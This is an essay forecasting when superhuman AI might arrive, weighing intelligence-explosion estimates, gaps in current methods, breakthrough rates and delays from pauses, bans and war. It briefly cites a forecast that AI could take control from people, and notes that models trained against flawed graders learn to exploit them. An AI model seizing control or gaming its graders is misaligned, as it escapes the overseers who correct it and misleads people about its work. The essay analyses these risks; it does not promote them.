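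In the same few weeks, Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. According to Zvi's summary, Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months at the present pace. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that the report shouldn't have surprised anyone, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

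Before the report, a typical forecast from people worried about AI was a few years slower. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he suggested that AI might do all AI research by 2030 or 2031, then make four or five years of progress in one year, and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033.

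These revisions aren't independent evidence, because they were prompted largely by a single document whose best evidence people couldn't read. If later data put the speed-up at 1.3, many of the new dates would have to move later together. Forecasts this near are also very sensitive to small changes. Zvi says of exponential growth in general that slightly different assumptions about the acceleration can shift the outcome by years.

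Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each new model will speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. METR's figures can't establish this, because progress would also double if AI gave research a single large boost that then faded.

### Why an explosion may not follow

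In a conversation with Kokotajlo and Patel, Erdil describes a scenario he doubts, in which AI systems keep getting better at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Each improvement would speed up the next through many factors of ten, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo sees a greater than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

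Kokotajlo's figure depends on AI taking over AI research in time and on progress then accelerating a lot. If he gave each step a 70% chance, the chance of both would be 49%, so he needs to be fairly confident of each. He does expect both, and he thinks that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would mostly disappear once progress accelerated. That could well happen, but those weaknesses might also prevent the acceleration in the first place.

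Both men told Patel that the gap between their views isn't huge. Even Erdil's 20% is a remarkably high probability for an event of this size happening within three years.

Naam had seen METR's report when he wrote his critique. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but says much of the change in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This only partly conflicts with METR's report, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because money can also buy experiments, data and staff. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew faster than before, Cotra's calculation overstates how much labour AI must be supplying.

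OpenAI's data give Naam some support. Since August 2025, the company's version of the index has risen only about a sixth faster than the public index has since the end of 2024. The two scales may not match exactly, but this looks far short of a doubling. If AI doubled the speed of research wherever people used it heavily, we would expect a larger speedup at OpenAI.

Naam's main evidence is that AI can reliably do only short tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of these tasks more than a hundredfold. This is a stronger objection to full automation than to METR's result. A researcher who can check the output and try again gains a lot from an assistant that fails often, but a laboratory without people needs AI that notices its own failures. It is therefore possible both that Anthropic has doubled its speed and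 that nobody is close to doing research without people.

Progress has also accelerated before for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI tested four measures of ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that improves results for a while, but further gains then require another. The faster progress since October 2025 could have a similar cause, though METR, which saw the redacted evidence, thinks AI's help now explains most of it.

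The strongest reason to take the loop seriously anyway is that AI research suits automation unusually well. A computer can run the code and score the resulting model, so an AI can practise on the work itself. Choosing what to investigate, a skill people in the field call research taste, is harder to practise. Zvi reports that many see it as the main reason humans are still needed. The models' failure to design a single useful test for METR suggests that they have little research taste as of 2026.

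### What this adds for 2046 and 2056

Superhuman AI could come much sooner without any explosion. Suppose that reaching it takes another 20, 40 or 60 years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If AI speeds progress up by a constant factor from the start of 2027, the dates become:

| Years of progress still needed | No speed-up | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2047 | 2042 | 2037 | 2034 |
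| 40 | 2067 | 2058 | 2047 | 2040 |
| 60 | 2087 | 2073 | 2057 | 2047 |

Someone who thinks superhuman AI is 40 years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 would usually count as a sceptic. If AI permanently doubled that pace, their expected date would move to 2047. But that pace depended on spending that multiplied every year. When that growth ends, AI would have to make up for the loss before it could keep total progress at twice the old rate. The table also assumes that AI speeds up whatever kind of progress is missing. If the remaining work requires long physical experiments, faster programmers will help less.

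An explosion within a few years would settle the matter for 2046, unless people stopped it. Its absence would settle very little. Erdil doubts that one will happen before 2029 and still has a median of 2040 for full automation, which is close to superhuman AI. His two figures imply what he thinks of the slower routes. If an explosion before 2029 has a 20% chance and would bring full automation with it, the other 30 percentage points by 2040 have to come from cases without one. That is a 37.5% chance over the 11 years from 2029, or about 4.2% a year. If we extend that yearly chance past 2040, we can see how the longer forecasts change with the probability of an early explosion:

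| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Full automation by 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 68% |
| 20% (Erdil) | 61% | 75% |
| 50% | 76% | 84% |

We assumed that the yearly chance is constant, which allows for an explosion in, say, 2035. Still, on these numbers, someone certain that nothing explosive would happen before 2029 could consider full automation slightly more likely than not by 2046, and more clearly so by 2056. Reducing the chance of an explosion before 2029 from Erdil's 20% to zero lowers the chance of full automation by 2056 by 7 percentage points. Raising it from 20% to 50% adds 9 points for 2056 and 15 for 2046, when the slower routes have had less time to succeed. Even at 50%, the chance of full automation by 2056 stays below 90%.

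## Do today's methods lack something that the trends do not show?

Trends in AI progress only cover abilities that somebody tests. Benchmark scores and time horizons could keep rising for years while AI systems remained unable to do something that intellectual work requires, such as learning on the job. Superhuman AI would then arrive much later than the trends suggest. Several well-known researchers think today's methods have such gaps.

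A common reply is that the trends already allow for such gaps. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from 2024, lists serious weaknesses of language models: their main training doesn't teach them to carry out long plans, they can't learn after it ends, and they remember only the text in front of them. The essay calls these limitations "already priced in", because past models had flaws too and researchers kept fixing them. It attributes about 35% of the improvement in language models since 2014 to better algorithms. Anyone who extends the trend therefore assumes that researchers will keep fixing flaws, not that today's models are good enough.

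This is a fair reply for flaws that lower the scores. But if no test requires a model to learn for months, its inability to do so doesn't affect the trend, and the trend doesn't show whether anyone is making progress on the problem, so we have to look at each missing ability separately.

### The AAAI survey

People who doubt today's methods often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society. A panel of 24 researchers prepared the society's report and gathered the views of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

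The question was about a method and gave no date. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2040 from a method that nobody has invented yet. Many researchers may well think this way, since the AI Impacts survey from about the same time gave 2042 as the date for automating all tasks. (The two surveys asked different people, so we can't be sure.)

About two-thirds of the respondents in AAAI (2025) worked mainly at universities, 19% were in corporate research, and a fifth were students. They could skip topics, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic.

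Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs such a mixture of neural networks and symbolic methods. Developers have moved some way towards it since the survey. Many of the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 come with proofs that a computer can check line by line, and a proof checker is a symbolic program. One could call this a scaled-up language model with a tool, or the hybrid Marcus wanted. We don't know which description the survey's respondents would accept, so it's hard to say whether the 76% were wrong about the methods of 2026.

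### Learning after training

A language model's parameters stay fixed once its training ends. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction only while it remains in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* cites Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for this objection. Patel argued that employees become valuable through months of small corrections, which a model never accumulates. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner play once, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to someone who has never touched the instrument. Sutton considers language models a dead end because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

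Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use. When training changes a network's parameters to suit a new task, the network tends to get worse at earlier ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and nobody has found a general solution.

The usual reply is that models may not need to change their parameters while they work. Context windows grew from about 8,000 tokens to about 125,000 in the 16 months after GPT-4 came out. A model can also write notes and search them later. Its developer can retrain it every few months on data from the work of thousands of copies, whereas a human expert has only one career to draw on.

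The ARC-AGI-3 test gives this reply some support. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a successor to the ARC puzzles that its co-founder François Chollet devised in 2019. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the release scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window.

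The same model therefore did much better once it had a better way to keep track of what it had found out. At least for these games, good notes seem to replace a lot of learning. But a person can master such a game in one sitting, so the test doesn't show whether notes would still be enough after a year in a job. They might not be, because a surgeon or an experienced editor knows many things that they couldn't write down.

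Patel himself no longer seems to think that this problem will take long to solve. In 2025 he expected that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032. By late 2026 he expected that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Toby Ord raises a harder version of the problem. He compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but isn't ready to run Apple. Some knowledge comes only from living through rare events, such as a financial crisis, and running more copies of an AI doesn't help if the event hasn't happened yet. He guesses that an AI might need anything from six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. If it took 20 years, an AI that was cleverer than anyone in 2040 would still not be better than the best people at every job in 2056. The delay would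 probably affect only a few kinds of work, so it matters most to someone who reads "practically all" very strictly.

### Learning from few examples

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. By that standard, the initial training of language models is inefficient. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, a few thousand times as much, and later models have used far more. This inefficiency matters more in new subjects, where superhuman AI would have to learn from a handful of results, than in subjects with plenty of text.

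The comparison is less one-sided if we count everything a child takes in. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes per second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, more than the text a typical language model learns from. LeCun concludes that text is the wrong material, and that machines should learn to predict how the physical world behaves, as infants do. He told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has founded a company to develop his alternative, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as the heads of the leading laboratories do in theirs.

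LeCun had also argued in 2023 that language models must fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong at each token, its chance of still being on track after n tokens is

(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 tokens. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* replies that the calculation holds only while a model reads just its own output. A model that runs its code and sees an error message gets new information and can correct itself. Later evidence clearly supports the reply, since models now complete tasks that take people many hours and require far more than 10,000 tokens. This weakens one of LeCun's arguments, but not his view that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world.

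Chollet's tests measure learning from few examples more directly. Each original ARC puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The 2024 essay argued that early language models did badly partly because they received the grids as long strings of numbers, and it predicted a score of 85% by the end of 2025. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%.

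Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that such scores mean what they seem to. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models a simpler set of similar puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. The best models often got as many answers right as people did, but their rules more often relied on superficial features of the grids. A model that relies on such shortcuts will fail on puzzles where they don't work. But if shortcuts explained most of the success on the older puzzles, we would expect models to keep scoring poorly on a new kind of test, and their scores on ARC-AGI-3 soon rose.

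Marcus's best-known objection is similar. He argues that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. A proof of an open problem can't be in the training data, so if even a modest share of OpenAI's October results are correct, models can go well beyond what they have read, at least in mathematics. His objection fits everyday work better. On real research tasks, OpenAI's agents still have a time horizon of only about 15 minutes at 80% success. Marcus denied in September that Astra amounts to AGI, and almost everyone who defines AGI as this report does would have to agree with him.

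### Work that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning made models much better at mathematics and programming after 2024, but it requires a way to check results that is inexpensive, fast and hard to fool. Most professional work lacks such a check. Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a café by trial and error, which might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it succeeded. If each attempt took a year, even a company with 1,000 cafés would need a century to make that many attempts.

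Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he describes the odd experiments people use to measure it, including simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These are closer to ordinary work than benchmarks are, but a few businesses can't show much about the rate of progress.

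Developers can try to get around the problem by asking another model to grade the work against a list of criteria, or by building simulations in which a year passes in minutes. They can also hope that habits learned in mathematics, such as checking one's own steps, carry over to other work. But a grader or a simulation is only as good as its maker's understanding of the job, and a model that practises against a flawed one learns to exploit the flaws. People learn to manage cafés without 100,000 attempts, so efficient learning from messy experience is possible, but this brings back the objection that today's models learn less well than people from few examples.

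The models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests that the gap was still wide in late 2026. But their rising success rate on OpenAI's own, messier research tasks suggests that the gap may eventually close.

### Physical skill

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make machines do things people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, but hard to make them do what a one-year-old does without effort, such as picking up an unfamiliar toy. His explanation for this, now known as Moravec's paradox, was that sight and movement have evolved for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand, so we are so good at the older skills that they feel easy.

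Ege Erdil therefore expects AI to have the most trouble with the abilities that evolution optimised for longest. He includes both movement and agency, the ability to pursue a goal over a long time in a changing environment, which every animal has to some degree. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing a project manager, because humans are bad at mathematics and so are easy to beat at it.

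The record of AI only partly fits the idea that skills which evolved earlier are harder to automate. The researchers surveyed in 2016 wrongly expected machines to fold laundry as well as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2021. But machines learned to recognise objects in photographs in the 2010s, well before they could write a decent essay, even though sight is far older than writing. The amount of available data seems to explain this order better than evolutionary age does, because the internet contained millions of labelled photographs. Records of people managing long projects, including their decisions and second thoughts, are much rarer.

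Superhuman AI as we have defined it needs no body, so clumsy robots would delay it only if a machine has to interact physically with the world to understand it. AAAI's report says that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone has, and that only interaction can supply it. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) makes a similar point about "tacit knowledge", which people have but don't write down, and about properties of objects that no video shows. The essay still predicts that AI will outsmart people before long, but that robots will take decades, mainly because someone has to build the factories, the mines and everything else they depend on.

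AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied AI concludes, fairly optimistically, that we may already have some or most of the building blocks, and that "so far, there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance. Robotics and AI researchers wrote it, and they have an incentive to say so, but they also have more experience of the field's difficulties than most people.

### Choosing what to ask

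Mathematicians can choose from infinitely many true statements, but nearly all of them are dull. Ord thinks that deciding which questions matter is more important than answering them, and that inventing a new branch of mathematics is more important still. For example, nobody could ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry until Claude Shannon had defined "information". Ord said in July 2026 that AI had shown no ability of this kind, though he allowed that it might come.

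The results since then refute the claim that AI can only repackage known mathematics, but they leave open whether it can find a problem worth solving. Before OpenAI's announcements of that autumn, an AI had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Ord was impressed because the proof connected two areas that nobody had known to be related. But people posed both this problem and the Navier–Stokes problem.

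Researchers are trying to turn this ability into something a machine can practise. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build on One Another* (2026) uses AI agents to propose new mathematical statements, and gives detailed instructions for judging them, which require the reviewer to record every objection. A conjecture fails if it is false, already known or routine, and an unclear one needs more work before anyone takes it up. A computer can help a great deal in checking whether a conjecture is false or already known. Judging whether it is routine is much harder, because people often recognise an important question only years later, when they see what it led to.

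The history of mathematics is a reason for some caution about calling any ability the last one AI needs to master. Ord notes that mathematicians used to spend something like half their time on numerical calculation, until calculators took it over, and that software later did the same for much of their algebra. Each time, people found that mathematics consisted mostly of something else. Proving theorems could likewise turn out to be only one layer of the work. Ord says AI may have one more layer to master, or ten, and that we can't tell which from rapid success on the current benchmark.

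### Has anyone proved it impossible?

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists went much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They argue that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time, and they offer a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which describes how people behave. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and the data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She is looking for a program A, no longer than some limit, that acts like a person slightly more often than random guessing would:

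Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B_s is the set of things a person might do in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and the ratio of their sizes is the chance of picking something a person might do by luck. n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

The proof then uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, if standard assumptions in computer science are right, no method can solve every case without the time required exploding as the strings get longer.

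Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the labelled strings from the puzzle, as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh strings. The program would beat chance if a perfect program exists, and otherwise it wouldn't. The test would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They say current systems appear to succeed because people don't test them rigorously enough.

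*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a mistake in how the argument uses D, which stands for human behaviour at the start but in the proof stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have long known, but not that human behaviour can't be learned. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, scramble their input so thoroughly that no learner could find the pattern. Human behaviour, however, has a lot of structure, as when chess players follow the rules of chess.

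Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already do. Every step stays the same if we replace human behaviour with labelled photographs, so the proof would imply that machines can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a famous collection of pictures, which they have done since 2012. It would also imply that they can't learn whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

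Someone might try to repair the proof by saying that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including those that scramble their input. Guerzhoy replies that human memory is limited, and that if the data include what people write down along the way, the learning problem may become much easier. He shows only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

Two further points weaken its relevance to 2056. First, predicting the next word of a text is a case of learning human behaviour from examples, and language models do it far better than chance even for very long texts. Second, superhuman AI doesn't have to behave like a person. A machine that proved theorems or designed drugs in a way completely unlike a person's would still count. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to calling AGI inevitable, because nobody has shown that the search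 for it must succeed, but a forecaster can give it a 60% chance without showing that.

### Room for new methods

Some of these critics expect machines to lack these abilities for decades, but others object mainly to the methods in use today. LeCun and Marcus each recommend a different method, and at Davos in January 2025 LeCun predicted that a new kind of AI would replace language models within three to five years. If today's methods have a flaw that only a new idea can fix, a forecast of superhuman AI in 2028 will be wrong unless someone has that idea almost immediately, while a forecast for 2056 allows thirty years to find it.

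Past advances give a rough idea of how many to expect. Deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in 2024. Two more advances thus followed in the 14 years after 2012, or one every seven years. If they arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

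1 − exp(−rt)

and the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events, gives the chance of two or more. For the slower rate in the table, we start in 1956 and add backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. That makes four advances in 70 years, or one every 17.5 years.

| Advances still needed | By 2028, one per 7 years | By 2046, one per 7 years | By 2056, one per 7 years | By 2046, one per 17.5 years | By 2056, one per 17.5 years |
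|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 94% | 99% | 68% | 82% |
| 2 | 3% | 78% | 93% | 32% | 51% |
| 3 | under 1% | 54% | 80% | 11% | 25% |
| 5 | under 1% | 16% | 43% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

If AI needs one more advance, it will very probably come by 2056 at either rate, but if AI needs ten, they almost certainly won't all come by then. Ord's uncertainty about the number of advances needed therefore matters at least as much as how fast people make them.

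One objection is that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. We picked these dates with hindsight, from a period when the field was doing unusually well, and other people would choose different ones. On our list, 26 years passed between backpropagation and the success of 2012, and an equally long gap after 2024 would last until 2050. New ideas also need time to take effect. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. If three advances are missing and all must arrive by 2051 rather than 2056 to allow for the same delay, the chance of getting them at the faster rate drops from 80% to 69%.

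A bigger problem is that the next advance may not be the one that AI needs. Researchers have known since 1989 that networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, and no later advance has solved this. Gott's formula, applied to those 37 years, gives only a 35% chance of a solution by 2046 and 45% by 2056, much less than the 99% chance of some advance. These estimates are probably too low, because far more people work on the problem now than in 1989. Better notes and longer context windows may also make a full solution unnecessary.

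Breakthroughs are somewhat predictable. The neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 used ideas from the 1980s, which finally worked because researchers had enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. The reasoning models of 2024 combined two existing techniques, language models and reinforcement learning. If many advances are old ideas that only need more computing power, more of them should arrive as computing power grows, at least until that growth slows. AI could also speed up the search for new ideas, but if it can't form new concepts, we can't count on it to find the one that's missing.

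Someone who accepts most of these objections and thinks two or three advances are still missing has good reason to dismiss forecasts of superhuman AI by 2028. But their probability of superhuman AI by 2056 could be anywhere from 25% to 93%, depending on which period of history they base it on. Ord, who has made several of these objections, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away.

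## What could delay superhuman AI that is technically within reach?

Even if researchers find every ability that today's methods lack, deliberate restraint, a war or a shortage of money could still delay superhuman AI.

How long a delay must last to push superhuman AI past 2056 depends on when it would otherwise have arrived. If it would have arrived in 2030, the delay must last more than 26 years, but if it would have arrived in 2055, two years are enough. A forecast gives probabilities for all these possible arrival years. Anna and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters from the beginning, both have a median of 2040, but Ben is much less certain. The table shows their probabilities if all progress stopped today and later resumed exactly where it had left off.

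| Length of the stop | Anna, by 2046 | Anna, by 2056 | Ben, by 2046 | Ben, by 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 92% | 61% | 73% |
| 2 years | 68% | 90% | 58% | 71% |
| 5 years | 55% | 86% | 52% | 68% |
| 10 years | 27% | 75% | 39% | 61% |
| 20 years | 0% | 27% | 0% | 39% |

A two-year stop lowers each forecast for 2056 by about two percentage points, because it matters only if superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived in the last two years before the deadline. The stop would have to last more than 16 years to make arrival by 2056 less likely than not, and just over six years to do the same for 2046.

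### The pauses of 2026

AI companies' pauses so far have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for just over two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next one (Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*).

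Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much delay such measures would cause. In the model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fast progress, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends making law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that AI is about to take over AI research.

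In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress, hoping for "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they reach critical levels of ability. He added that pacing does not mean halting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If Amodei got everything he wanted, Anna's forecast for 2056 would drop from 92% to about 90%.

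Lifland thinks that making superhuman AI safe will take many years of slowdown, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume development, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing. A ban in one country thus delays superhuman AI mainly by the length of that country's lead, plus any time its rivals lose by having nobody to copy.

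### Would a ban hold?

Some people want a ban with no end date. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a demand from late 2025, backed by prominent AI scientists and Nobel laureates, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). They define it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), a definition that would certainly cover superhuman AI.

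The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so the bill's chances have improved somewhat. But Donald Trump, who told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence", can veto bills until January 2029. OpenAI's proposal for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people might not prevent superhuman AI, because it doesn't specify how far above people the limit should be.

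Ord argues for a moratorium, which would stay in place until somebody made a convincing case for lifting it, rather than a pause, after which development would resume by default. He thinks the United States and China could agree on a moratorium, because leaders will want to protect their own families and countries once the danger is visible. Each side would have to check that the other was complying. He cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the Americans cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open for the other side to see. The United States and China could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in the same way.

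Ord's precedent for restraint is human cloning. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, even though the United States has no federal law against it. Ord argues that most researchers don't want to clone people, so the norm works without inspectors in every laboratory. This restraint has lasted 30 years, which is as long as restraint on AI would have to last.

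Restraint over the hydrogen bomb lasted three months. In October 1949 the scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the weapon. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955.

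Superhuman AI seems more like the hydrogen bomb than like human cloning. Very capable AI could give a government an advantage over its rivals and earn a lot of money, whereas a cloned child would do neither. Countries limited nuclear weapons by treaty only after they had built them.

A ban on AI would at first be easier to enforce than a ban on cloning, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. This advantage would shrink as chips and algorithms improved. If superhuman AI requires a $100 billion training run when the ban begins, and chips and algorithms each keep doubling in efficiency every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $1.5 million twenty years later. A ban that lasts until 2056 would therefore have to hold back chips and algorithms too, or governments would have to monitor a steadily growing number of people. Ord suggests extending the limits to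 the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. He also concedes that a moratorium could backfire, because developers might accumulate chips and wait just below the limit, ready to race ahead when the moratorium ends. They would then make up some of the lost time, so a ten-year moratorium could delay superhuman AI by less than ten years.

### War, bankruptcy and shortages

In Forethought's essay, Ord mentions a burst investment bubble and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among the changes the world might see by 2035. The invasion would be more serious for the chip supply, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Replacing Taiwan's whole chip industry would take longer, because the new factories would all need the same scarce machines and trained staff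 at once.

Suppose a war stops effective compute from growing for ten years, starting in 2030. In the version of Cotra's model in which growth slows in 2030, the world would then have only as much effective compute in 2056 as it would otherwise have had in 2046. The chance of having enough compute by 2056 falls from 75% to 61%, and the chance by 2046 falls from 61% to 41%. A war could also speed up progress, because governments at war often spend heavily on technology they had neglected, and existing chips would keep running.

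A collapse of investment would probably delay superhuman AI less than news coverage would suggest. If the budget for the largest training run fell by 90% and never recovered, the tenfold reduction would equal about four years of growth in the slower version of the model. A 99% cut would equal about eight years. These estimates are somewhat too low, because struggling companies would also lay off researchers and algorithms would improve more slowly. Still, internet use grew every year between 2000 and 2002, while technology shares on the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters. Shortages of power and chips would slow the growth of computing rather than end it, and the slower version of the model already assumes some slowdown of this kind.

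Supersonic passenger flight shows that a stall can last much longer. Airliners became faster for decades, and in 1976 Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound. The trend did not continue. Fuel had become expensive, and the United States had stopped funding its own supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Only two airlines bought Concorde, which made its last flight in 2003. Fifty years after its first commercial service, airline passengers travel no faster than they did in the 1960s. A stall of that length, beginning today, would delay superhuman AI until well after 2056.

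Engineers knew how to build supersonic airliners, but airlines earned more by carrying more people at lower speeds. AI companies could likewise earn more from cheap systems that handle routine office work, if customers were content with them. Two differences make a fifty-year stall less likely for AI. A better AI model helps its developer build the next one, whereas a faster airliner doesn't help anyone design its successor. And armed forces, which kept buying supersonic aircraft after the airlines gave up, would probably keep paying for better AI.

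### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect slow change. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, with very large effects that take decades, and to remain under human control. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Progress can be fast at the first stage and slow at the other two. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers.

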